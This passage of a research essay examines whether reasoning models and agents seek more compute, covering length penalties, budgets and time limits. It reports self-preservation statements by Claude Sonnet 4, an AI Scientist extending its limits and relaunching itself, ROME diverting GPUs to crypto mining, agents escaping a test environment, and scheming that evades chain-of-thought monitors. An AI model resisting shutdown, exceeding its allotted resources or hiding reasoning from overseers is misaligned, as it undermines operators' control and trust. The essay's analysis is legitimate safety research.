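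Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. Yet they found harmful overthinking in only 11% of multiple-choice answers, compared with 24% of free-form ones. The two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty, but the result is hard to explain by guessing alone.

They also examined 4,842 reasoning chains that reached a right answer and then abandoned it. Faulty logic and misreadings of the image caused most of these losses, while arithmetic slips caused only a few. Text-only models also abandoned right answers on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

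Zhang and colleagues describe how this can happen in text-only reasoning. They divided the reasoning chains of four large models into smaller thoughts, each with its own proposed answer. In one common pattern, the Explorer, the model may find the right answer early but keeps trying alternatives. In the other, Late Landing, it converges on a single answer near the end. They attribute overthinking mainly to excessive checking and exploration. Both habits are useful in moderation, which suggests that a single chain can contain both useful and wasted reasoning.

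### The best length for a trained model

Probing shows where a trained model could have stopped reasoning. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) instead compared the accuracy of models trained to write at different lengths. They trained three small models, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, with several kinds of length penalty at different strengths, and kept the rest of the training setup the same.

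In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version with a penalty reached 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the version without one reached only 19.5% at over 12,000. The version without a penalty didn't use GRPO's division by each answer's own length, so that division can't explain why its answers were longer than the best length.

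Nohara and colleagues also recorded how often a model's most common answer to a problem was right. This rate kept rising as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers fell. Accuracy fell there because the model's answers to the same problem also varied more.

Suppose a model that writes briefly gives the right answer in 90% of its attempts on 50 of 100 problems, while a model that writes at length does so in only 60% of its attempts, but on 70 problems. Ignoring occasional successes on the other problems, the longer writing lowers accuracy in a single attempt from 45% to 42% but raises accuracy under majority voting over many attempts from 50% to 70%. The extra tokens are then not worthwhile for an operator who takes one answer, but may be for an operator who can sample many.

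Growth past the best length is hard to explain on either view that treats growth as useful, because a reward for correct answers doesn't encourage it. Part of the explanation may be that Nohara and colleagues measured the peaks on test problems, and the best length on the training problems could have been greater. The effect also wasn't universal, since Qwen3-1.7B did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

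### Repetition in small models

DeepSeek's small early models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning brought substantial gains only when the team moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It concludes that a base model needs enough capacity to use long reasoning.

Small models can benefit from long chains of thought if they have learned suitable material first, so size isn't the whole explanation. In a later run, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. The model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% after training only to imitate R1's reasoning.

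Repetition also appeared in *To Think or Not to Think*, where researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with a reward for length itself. Answers to the same questions became longer over training, but the later growth tended to coincide with more frequent loops, in which a model went back over the same steps. This doesn't show that R1-Zero's growth was of the same kind, since its reward ignored length and its accuracy rose.

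### Anthropic's inverse-scaling study

Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship program and several other institutions looked for cases in which more reasoning does harm. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. The tasks fall into four groups:

- simple counting questions with distracting details
- regression tasks, which ask for a numerical prediction, with features that are misleading guides to the answer
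- logic puzzles in which the model must keep track of many constraints
- questions about behavior that would be worrying in an advanced AI, such as a wish to survive

In one of the counting questions, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The question is how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned longer. In their chains of thought, they tried to use the probability in the calculation, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the irrelevant details.

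These results show that accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer, even on questions that are easy for a person. A system that chose its reasoning length only for accuracy would have stopped early on the fruit question. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

In the last group, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. Without reasoning, the model tended to dismiss the subject and deny any sense of self-preservation. When it had a large reasoning budget, it often said it would prefer to keep interacting with people, and described reluctance and concern about losing that ability.

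Gema and colleagues describe Sonnet 4's result as a self-reported survival instinct, put "subjective" in quotation marks when they write of the model's preferences, and claim only that longer reasoning may reinforce such behavior. This is a more cautious reading than saying that longer reasoning brings out the basic drives on Omohundro's list, which includes both self-preservation and computing power. Most of the models they tested gave stable answers on the safety tasks at every reasoning length. They recommend running safety tests over the full range of lengths, because a test with short reasoning could miss a change like Sonnet 4's.

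Sonnet 4 was also answering questions about its own survival, with no opportunity to act to protect itself. Longer reasoning gave it more room to elaborate on a theme the question had raised, much as the fruit question led models to elaborate on the 61%. The survival questions have no answer key, unlike the fruit question, so the experiment can't show whether the longer answers describe the model more accurately than the short ones.

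## Whether length yields to prices and limits

If most of the reasoning in a model's long answers is unnecessary, a per-token penalty on its reward should teach it to write less with little loss of accuracy. If the length is useful, accuracy should fall as the token budget tightens, first on the hardest questions.

Neither result would rule out a drive for compute, because the classical oracle would also write less if every token lowered its reward. The oracle would behave differently from a model with a mere habit of writing at length if a limit made it get fewer answers right and it had a way around that limit. Most of the models below had no way around their limits.

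### Length penalties in training

The simplest penalty is a fixed deduction for each token, as in the token-price model. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use a relative one, which compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i has ℓ_i tokens, and the shortest and longest answers in the group have ℓ_min and ℓ_max, the rule computes

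$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A right answer gets λ_i added to its ordinary reward. A wrong answer gets λ_i only if λ_i is negative, and otherwise gets 0.

Suppose a group's answers range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Right answers of 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens get length rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer gets 0 at 2,000 or 6,000 tokens, −0.25 at 8,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. Because a wrong answer's length reward is never positive, the model can't earn a bonus by giving up quickly. If the length reward is added to a reward of 1 for a right answer, even the longest right answer totals 0.5, which is more than any wrong answer gets.

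The penalty per token varies under this rule. In the example, each extra token lowers a right answer's score by 1/8,000 of a point. If all the answers had between 5,900 and 6,100 tokens, each extra token would lower it by 1/200. The shortest right answers keep their advantage however short the whole group becomes, so the pressure to shorten eases only when shorter answers start being wrong.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes a simpler penalty, which deducts an amount proportional to length from the reward for both right and wrong answers. The researchers included wrong answers because they didn't want a model to waste tokens on a problem it couldn't solve. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore scores higher than a wrong answer of 6,000, which works against the lengthening of failed answers that Fatemi and colleagues observed.

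Under GRPO, even a tiny per-token penalty can have a large effect. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only by the length penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the penalty cancels out. A penalty of a millionth of a point per token then pushes toward shorter answers as hard as one a thousand times larger. On questions with mixed results, differences in correctness dominate, so a small penalty has little effect.

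Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added an instruction to each question to think for a given number of tokens, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens written, and α is 0.0003. A right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. One that misses it by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. The model also loses reward for stopping early, so it has to keep writing even if it already has the answer.

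A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. Wrong answers earn nothing, and a right answer earns

$$\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. A right answer of exactly the maximum length earns 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, it earns the full reward once it is about 1,667 tokens under the maximum, and nothing if it is that far over.

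On mathematics, the average length came within about 3% of the target, though answers that were too long partly offset answers that were too short. On tests unlike the training questions, such as law-school admission problems, the error was 20 to 40%. The version with exact targets was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens and no targets, and L1-Max matched that model. So a few hundred training steps made reasoning length adjustable with almost no loss of accuracy, apart from any loss the 4,000-token cap had already caused in both models.

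Developers have since used the method with larger budgets. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model from the Korean company Naver for about 300 steps with exact length targets and then about 100 steps with maximum lengths, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a penalty that applies only near the cap:

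$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - n}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & n > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

DAPO subtracts 0.5 from the reward for an answer of 18,432 tokens. Right answers otherwise earn 1 and wrong ones −1. The penalty reaches 1 at the length cap, so a right answer that just reaches it earns 0. The developers added the penalty to reduce the noise that a hard cutoff adds to training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38% to 41%. DAPO's answers averaged about 5,000 tokens, so most were probably too short to lose anything.

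Some length penalties shorten answers substantially. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a penalty meant to shorten answers to easy problems more than answers to hard ones cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 1,629 tokens to 218. Accuracy fell on the simple tests but rose slightly on AIME 2024. With *DLER*, whose penalty is plain truncation, training on a small dataset shortened answers by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Merging the weights of the original and retrained models restored the accuracy and still left answers 47% shorter.

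### Limits and effort settings in use

Operators can also limit reasoning after training, without changing the reward. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with budget forcing in *s1*. If the model reaches its limit, software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the software can add "Wait" so that it continues.

Their model had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. Forcing it to keep reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. Here the model had tried to stop when more reasoning would have helped, whereas a system that accurately sought compute to get right answers would have continued.

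The Qwen3 models have a thinking budget, which lets an operator stop the reasoning at a chosen point and still get an answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this ability to answer from incomplete reasoning as a by-product of training the models on examples with and without reasoning.

Cutting a model off works less well when the cap covers the answer as well as the reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a cap of 256 total tokens per problem. The model solved 87.5% of the problems with thinking turned off but only 18.0% with it on, because 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the cap. The few that finished were all correct. Thinking caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 for the non-thinking mode. The model didn't shorten its reasoning to fit the cap, which software enforced, and it got no reward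 for planning around the limit.

A model's accuracy without reasoning can also depend on how the reasoning is removed. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares turning thinking off with leaving it on but cutting the thoughts to zero tokens. Models write no reasoning in either case, but some recent ones, including Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models, were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video when their thoughts were cut than when thinking was off.

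With an effort setting, the user instead indicates how much reasoning they want, and the model decides when to stop. OpenAI's o1 had three such settings, and on ARC Prize's puzzles the highest used about three times as many tokens as the lowest. In Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, the setting is an extra line in the prompt. Its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to it, because the line doesn't cut off the reasoning.

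*Sanzaru* (2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, succeeded about half as often when its thinking was capped. The model played 216 episodes of a bomb-defusal game for teams of agents under each of three conditions, and succeeded in 20.4% with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 59.7% with no cap. On the harder episodes, where several actions had to remain correct as the bomb changed, success rose from 8.3% with thinking off to 50.0% with no cap.

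Compared with no thinking, thinking capped at 4,096 tokens mostly reduced hesitation. Episodes that ran out of time fell from 75 to 41, but episodes that ended in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. The researchers conclude that this first increase in budget helped teams act without making their actions more accurate. The counts suggest a small improvement in accuracy, though, since the success rate among episodes that didn't run out of time rose from 31% to 38%. The large gain came only without the cap, so in this game the cap removed reasoning that the model needed.

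### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

DeepSeek released two versions of one model in December 2025, with different length penalties. DeepSeek-V3.2 was for everyday use, and DeepSeek (2025) described it as balancing its reasoning against length. The company wrote that the other version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, did better on complex tasks but needed more tokens. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the developers made Speciale to investigate "the potential of extended thinking" and reduced its length penalty during reinforcement learning.

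Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces the report's scores and token counts. On AIME 2025, V3.2 scored 93.1% with about 16,000 tokens, and Speciale scored 96.0% with about 23,000. On the February 2025 round of HMMT, a harder competition, V3.2 scored 92.5% with 19,000 tokens, and Speciale scored 99.2% with 27,000.

If length caused the whole difference, about 7,000 extra tokens raised accuracy on AIME by 2.9 percentage points, less than one problem in 30. In the token-price model, those tokens would be worthwhile only at a price below about 0.000004 of a right answer per token. On HMMT, 8,000 extra tokens added 6.7 points, so they would be worthwhile at up to about twice that price. The stronger penalty in V3.2 thus seems to have cut token use by about 30% and lowered accuracy more on the harder test.

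Speciale also trained only on reasoning data and used an additional dataset and reward method for mathematical proofs, so some of its advantage may come from these differences rather than from length. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.5% on the same HMMT problems with 16,000 tokens, so a model can score nearly as high without the extra length. Kellogg notes that DeepSeek itself considered Speciale too verbose for real deployment.

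The table collects the savings and losses from the different controls.

| Control | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, GSM8K, 7-billion-parameter model | 1,629 → 218 | lower | *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* |
| Truncation penalty with merged weights | 47% fewer | recovered | *DLER* |
| Thinking turned off, GSM8K | 744 → 153 | about equal | *The Coupling Tax* |
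| Cap of 4,096 thinking tokens, bomb-defusal game | not given | 59.7% → 30.6% | *Sanzaru* |
| V3.2 instead of Speciale, AIME 2025 | 23,000 → 16,000 | 96.0% → 93.1% | Kellogg |
| V3.2 instead of Speciale, HMMT February 2025 | 27,000 → 19,000 | 99.2% → 92.5% | Kellogg |

On grade-school mathematics, models can give up most of their reasoning with little loss in performance, as the by-product view would suggest. The losses on the game and on HMMT are harder to explain on that view. They fit the idea, shared by both of the other views, that longer reasoning helps on difficult problems.

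### Penalties that cut too much and models that don't stop

A penalty can also remove reasoning that hard questions need. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* tested a competing method at a high setting and found that answers on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 became much shorter and accuracy fell significantly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a more abrupt failure, in which accuracy collapses as answers get shorter, often early in training. One possible reason is that a model learns brevity from easy questions, where the shorter of two right answers scores higher, and then applies it to questions that need more steps.

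Several methods therefore lower the price on difficult questions. The survey describes one that applies the length penalty only to questions the model already answers well. Another, which Nohara and colleagues used in their comparison of reasoning lengths, gives each answer the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\, n \,\max\!\left(a, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where a is the share of the group's G answers that are right and β sets the strength of the penalty. With 16 answers per question, a token costs 15 times as much on a question that the model gets right 15 times as on one it gets right once.

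Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *LEASH* that any fixed length penalty is hard to tune because the model's abilities change during training. They treat length as a constraint instead. Methods of this type raise the penalty while answers are longer than the target and lower it when they are shorter.

When Guan and colleagues compared chains of thought that the same model wrote for the same question, the share of tokens that came after accuracy had peaked differed by about 20 percentage points between two chains, on average. Even a well-chosen cap will therefore often stop one chain too early and let another run too long. A method that decides during the reasoning when to stop could in principle do better, but the researchers' ideal version of it uses the right answers to pick the stopping points.

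The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which two small models, the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, kept reasoning indefinitely on a noticeable fraction of prompts. Without a cap, they filled all the available space and scored near zero. The researchers set a budget of 32,000 tokens, after which software ended the reasoning.

The extra tokens lowered the expected reward, so generating them wasn't in-episode compute seeking, though it resembles a drive for more compute. The researchers suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own answers, since larger models in the same families stop more reliably. If they are right, rewarding finished answers during training helps teach a model to stop.

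### Agents that pay for computation

Language models usually face a token price only in training, and the price rarely varies enough to show how they respond to it. Game-playing agents offer a simpler test. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) charged such agents for each decision in 46 Atari games.

The ordinary agent, a Deep Q-Network (DQN), learns the expected reward of each action and makes 12 decisions per second of play. The modified agent, Compute DQN, also chooses how long to repeat an action before it decides again. It can make as few as 1.5 decisions per second. If a decision leads to an action lasting τ steps, the reward for it is

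$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} r_{t+\tau} - c$$

where c is the price of the decision and γ is the discount factor. The researchers set c for each game by dividing a trained DQN's total reward by the number of decisions it made. At that price, the ordinary agent's entire reward would go toward paying for its decisions.

Compute DQN made 3.6 decisions per second on average, and DQN made 3.4 times as many. Compute DQN also scored higher on 75% of the games, with scores from 30% below DQN's to 487% above. Both agents had a training budget of 40 million decisions, so Compute DQN trained on more of each game. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that this extra experience explains the scores, because the games with the largest reductions in decisions weren't reliably the ones with the largest gains in score.

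The agent was selective in reducing how often it made decisions. In Pong, it made them more often shortly before it had to hit the ball and less often while the ball was moving away. In Breakout, it made them more often as the ball sped up and less often when the ball was trapped behind the wall of blocks.

In three games, the researchers also varied the price from a tenth of its usual level to ten times that level. Agents made fewer decisions as the price rose, and their rate approached 12 per second as the price neared zero. They could still play Pong well with very few decisions, but a high price lowered their scores in Breakout and Asterix.

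The result shows that training can make an agent's use of computation respond to its price, but it doesn't rule out that the agent has an instrumental reason to use compute. Compute DQN estimates the value of its options, including those that use more decisions, and picks the best, which makes it closer to the classical oracle than a model that has only learned a habit of writing at length. An agent that uses compute as a means should be especially responsive to price, because it weighs the price of a decision against the benefit.

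*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to language-model agents. The agents could write a new plan before acting or continue with an old one, and the training objective allowed for a deduction proportional to a new plan's length. Before any training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency, and it did worse when it planned before every action, even with no deduction for length. A smaller model was trained to imitate examples of planning and then trained with reinforcement learning. It learned to replan when needed, and it learned faster than an otherwise similar agent that never planned. Constant replanning made the agents' behavior erratic, so the task itself discouraged some excess computation.

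### Time limits in OWE-Bench

Agents built on current models can work for hours, so the time they leave unused also shows how they treat a budget. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The score doesn't depend on time or tokens, so agents can use more computation within the limit without penalty, as in R1-Zero's training. There is also no passing mark at which the work is finished.

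Six models ran under time limits ranging from 1/128 of each task's full time to all of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used essentially all of the available time at every limit, and kept working while they waited for commands to finish. Anthropic's models stopped on their own, Claude Fable 5.2 after using 82 to 88% of each limit and Claude Opus 5.5 after using 60 to 75%.

All six models scored higher with more time. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable 5.2 led by about 10 points at the full time. An agent that cared only about its score would have reason to use any time that could still improve its work. Astra's behavior fits that description, but it fits equally well with that of a contractor who works the full eight hours after being told to do the best job possible in that time.

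Time is also an unreliable measure of compute. Over the full limit, Astra used 95% of its time and averaged 88.8 million tokens per attempt, while Fable 5.2 used only 86% of its time but averaged 210.7 million tokens, more than twice as many. Astra still cost more per attempt, at $234.63 compared with $105.08 for Fable 5.2.

The Claude models used a similar share of their time limits even though the limits differed by a factor of 128, which suggests that they planned their work around the deadline. If they had stopped early only because they had run out of useful work, the time they used should have depended on the task and changed little with the limit.

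To test this, the researchers told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours and changed nothing else. When told it had eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. It still finished most of the eight-hour runs within four hours, and no run reached its limit. When told it had four hours, it often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour.

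The stated deadline therefore worked like an effort setting for Opus 5.5. But GLM-5.3, an open model, spent the same number of hours on the aircraft and got the same score whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen.

### Token prices and scheming

A penalty on tokens might also discourage reasoning unrelated to the task. *Scheming AIs* makes a version of this argument. Before a schemer starts on a problem, it has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goals. A model that is only trying to solve the problem can skip that step. If the extra reasoning takes 10 steps out of 10,000, the schemer spends about 0.1% of its computation without improving its score, and training might select against even a small inefficiency.

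*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a LessWrong essay, doubts that this pressure matters for models like R1-Zero. Its author imagines a model that begins each chain of thought with a short passage of scheming and then gets about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero did, with a mild length penalty. The author gives a 75% probability that training would not remove the passage. The author does estimate a lower risk of scheming than they would have in 2022, but mainly for other reasons, such as the influence of human writing on how models reason.

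The arithmetic partly supports the doubt. At a token price of 0.00001, a 100-token passage lowers the reward by 0.001, a thousandth of the reward for a right answer. On a question with mixed results, that is tiny compared with the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. On a question that every attempt gets right, GRPO's normalization makes the price matter more. If the lengths in the group have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, leaving out the passage raises an answer's advantage by about 0.05, which could add up over thousands of updates.

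GRPO can favor an answer without the passage only if the model sometimes writes one. If every answer in every group starts with the same 100 tokens, those tokens add the same length penalty to each, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. This is the poor exploration problem that the essay mentions. The penalty is more likely to prevent a rare habit from spreading than to remove one already present in every answer.

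A per-token penalty also applies equally to scheming and to any other reasoning that doesn't affect the score. If the reward covers only correctness, that includes reasoning about whether an answer could hurt someone or whether the model's operators would object to a shortcut. Training could remove this reasoning along with the scheming.

The length penalty also applies to written tokens, not to the computation inside each forward pass. A model could reduce the penalty by abbreviating, dropping connecting words or leaving steps unwritten, any of which would make its chain of thought harder for people to check. Scheming that needed few or no written words would incur almost no penalty.

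There is little direct evidence on how much length penalties reduce readability. In a comment on *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a reader with examples from an OpenAI model reported that its reasoning had become less legible during reinforcement learning. The comment doesn't attribute this to a length penalty, and other features of the training could have caused it. The essay itself gives a 70% probability that ordinary models will be able to follow the topics of at least 99% of chains of thought from models trained in 2025 and 2026, unless developers deliberately make them harder to understand. Following the topic is a fairly low standard, though, since a monitor may need to know exactly what a model intends to do.

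### Budgets that a system could change

None of these controls let the model set its own budget. When software cuts off a chain of thought, the model has no alternative, so it isn't obeying the limit. The models that Aggarwal and Welleck trained did learn to follow a requested length, but nothing they wrote could change the target, so training gave them no practice in leaving alone a limit they could change.

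The reward itself wouldn't teach that restraint, because a reward for staying within a budget also rewards enlarging the budget if the model can do so. Suppose a model trained like L1-Max could edit the maximum length that the scoring program uses. With α at 0.0003, a right answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.5 under a maximum of 3,000. If the model raised the maximum to 4,667, the same answer would earn the full reward of 1.

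The same applies to a price. Compute DQN made fewer decisions when the penalty for each one, c, was higher, but it couldn't change c. If one of its actions had lowered c, it would have learned to value that action for the reward it saved. So an agent that responds well to a price may still try to change it.

The Claude models' early stopping in OWE-Bench is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because a system that wanted as much computation as possible would have used the remaining time available to it. But a system that wanted compute only to improve its score might also stop once it judged the work good enough, and still take more machines when it expected them to help.

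Whether a model would respect a limit it could change depends largely on how it interprets the limit. Opus 5.5 may have treated the deadline in OWE-Bench as a statement of how much work the researchers wanted, in which case it might also respect an adjustable limit. Or it may have treated the deadline only as a fact about when the run would end, in which case it would have no particular reason to leave an adjustable limit alone. The deadline was both, so the results fit either interpretation.

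## Whether models that can act obtain more compute than they were given

An agent is a language model that also uses tools, for example to run code. R1-Zero's remaining token allowance, B_t, could only shrink as it wrote, but a tool can add to an agent's allowance. If g(a_t) is what the agent's latest action adds, measured in tokens, then

$$B_{t+1} = B_t - 1 + g(a_t)$$

An agent that can extend its own time limit or start a second machine has some actions with positive g, so it meets a condition of the classical argument that R1-Zero did not meet.

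A per-token penalty also covers less of what a model uses when it can act. *BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether agents can predict their own resource use, separates an internal budget for the tokens of the model's reasoning from an external budget for the resources an agent commits in its environment. The external resources it describes include warehouse stock and credit, and rented computers would also belong there. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, a 50-token command lowers the reward by 0.0005, whether the program it starts runs for a second or for ten hours. NVIDIA rates its A100 processor at up to 312 trillion operations per second, and ten hours at that rate is about as much arithmetic as it takes to generate 150 million tokens with R1.

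Training an agent to save tokens can therefore move work from the chain of thought into programs. Operators will often welcome this, since a short script can test every pair of variables in a logic puzzle with far less compute than a model would use to write out each check. The concern is computation that the operator didn't agree to.

### From allotted to acquired compute

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build programs that match their own abilities but take little compute to run, sets unusually clear limits on compute. Each agent gets one A100, eight processor cores, ten hours and 5 million tokens. It may call its own model for help, but those calls count against the token budget, and it can check its remaining time and tokens at any time. An agent that uses all of this has still used only the compute it was given, as have the agents in OWE-Bench that worked until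 their deadlines.

The table orders some ways of getting more computation, from clearly allotted to clearly acquired.

| Action | Status |
|---|---|
| Running a longer program on the machine provided | allotted |
| Calling parallel copies of the model within the token budget | allotted |
| Asking the operator for more time or machines | allotted if the operator agrees and hasn't been misled |
| Extending a time limit in a file the agent may edit | depends on what the operator meant the limit to do |
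| Using another account's quota without approval | acquired |
| Using machines that belong to outsiders without their consent | acquired |

An agent is permitted to use only the compute its operator grants, though software may let it use much more. In *AgentSLABench* (2026), each task specifies how much processor capacity, memory, running time and network use an agent may have. The container around the agent enforces those limits, so the agent would have to break out of it to exceed them. By contrast, a limit that exists only in a policy document depends on the agent following it.

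Time limits are the hardest to classify because operators set them for different reasons. An operator may set one to cap the computation they are willing to pay for, or only to stop programs that hang. An agent that extends the first kind of limit has obtained more compute than it was given, but one that extends the second kind may have done what a human programmer would do.

### Three explanations for taking compute

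An agent that takes its task literally may obtain extra compute because a limit keeps it from finishing, and it removes the limit as it would fix a bug. Such an agent would probably take more only when the task calls for it, and would usually stop once someone makes clear that the limit matters.

Another possibility is that the agent has learned to seek reward, like the fitness-seekers described earlier. Such an agent takes compute when it expects that to raise its score, even if it understands that the operator would object. It would also tamper with the scoring if that were easier. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had left their test environment in July and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were being scored. The incident is relevant to whether an agent's ambitions stay within an episode, but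 it isn't a case of seeking compute.

An agent with a lasting aim to gain resources would take compute that its current task doesn't need and try to keep it after the task ended. The classical oracle could resemble either this agent or the reward-seeker, depending on whether its goal extends beyond the current question.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known early case is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2024. The system used existing language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper about the results. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a 2024 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the safety section of Sakana's paper. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that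 relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to intervene. Mowshowitz took these as toy examples of instrumental convergence, in which a system tried to get more compute and more copies of itself in order to write a paper.

A commenter who had read the released code disagreed. The system was supposed to edit an experiment script, which was run by a separate program it couldn't change. In an earlier version of the code, the time limit appears to have been in the experiment script, so the system was editing a file it was supposed to edit. The released instructions included no rule against changing the limit. The relaunch may have come from a confusing instruction that "we will run" a certain command after each change, which the model seems to have taken as a request to include the command in its code. The commenter couldn't confirm this account, because the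 published screenshots didn't match the released code.

Sakana's workflow makes literal task-solving a more plausible explanation. It returned time-outs and error messages to the coding assistant, which had up to four attempts to fix the code. Extending the time limit is a crude way to fix a time-out that is presented as a fault. The relaunched processes were also copies of an experiment script, not of the language model that wrote it.

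Still, Sakana said it had imposed the time limits, so the system went beyond what its developers wanted. Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who extends a timeout to make a failing test pass. The commenter thought the engineer had probably misunderstood the job, but added that the behavior is unwanted whatever the reason.

The case provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the system ran on general-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody showed that they had learned this behavior from verifiable rewards. The system also showed no sign of a lasting aim, since it used all the extra time and processes for the experiment it was running.

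### ROME and the diverted processors

A later case did arise during reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model from teams at the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the violations recurred over several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. They report that the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, and in one instance had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine.

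This compute didn't serve the task. ROME's programming tasks came with unit tests, which check whether code works, and mining doesn't help code pass a test. The developers state that no prompt had requested these actions and that the tasks didn't require them. So literal task-solving doesn't explain the mining well, and neither does reward-seeking, unless the agent was mistaken about what would raise its score.

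A lasting aim to gain resources fits the bare description better, because mining produces money, which can buy computing power. But the developers' account doesn't mention the agent keeping any proceeds or spending them on computation. It also doesn't include the number of episodes or any reasoning in which the agent explains its actions. The developers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but don't name a goal that the mining served.

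The agent may instead have reproduced mining scripts like those in public code. If it did so in some attempts that also passed their tests, training could have reinforced the mining along with the useful steps, just as it can reinforce a pointless detour in a chain of thought. Or the agent may have installed software that contained a hidden miner. That would also be consistent with the logs, which show the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic. Comparing the agent with the model before reinforcement learning would help show whether the training was responsible.

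News coverage presented the incident as a clearer case than the developers' account supports. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) attributes to the research team the claim that ROME discovered unauthorized ways to acquire resources "in pursuing its training objective". That would closely match the classical prediction, but the developers' statement that the tasks didn't require these actions counts against that reading. The incident shows that an agent in training can use processors in ways nobody authorized, but it is weak evidence that the agent wanted more computation for itself.

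### Agents without a task

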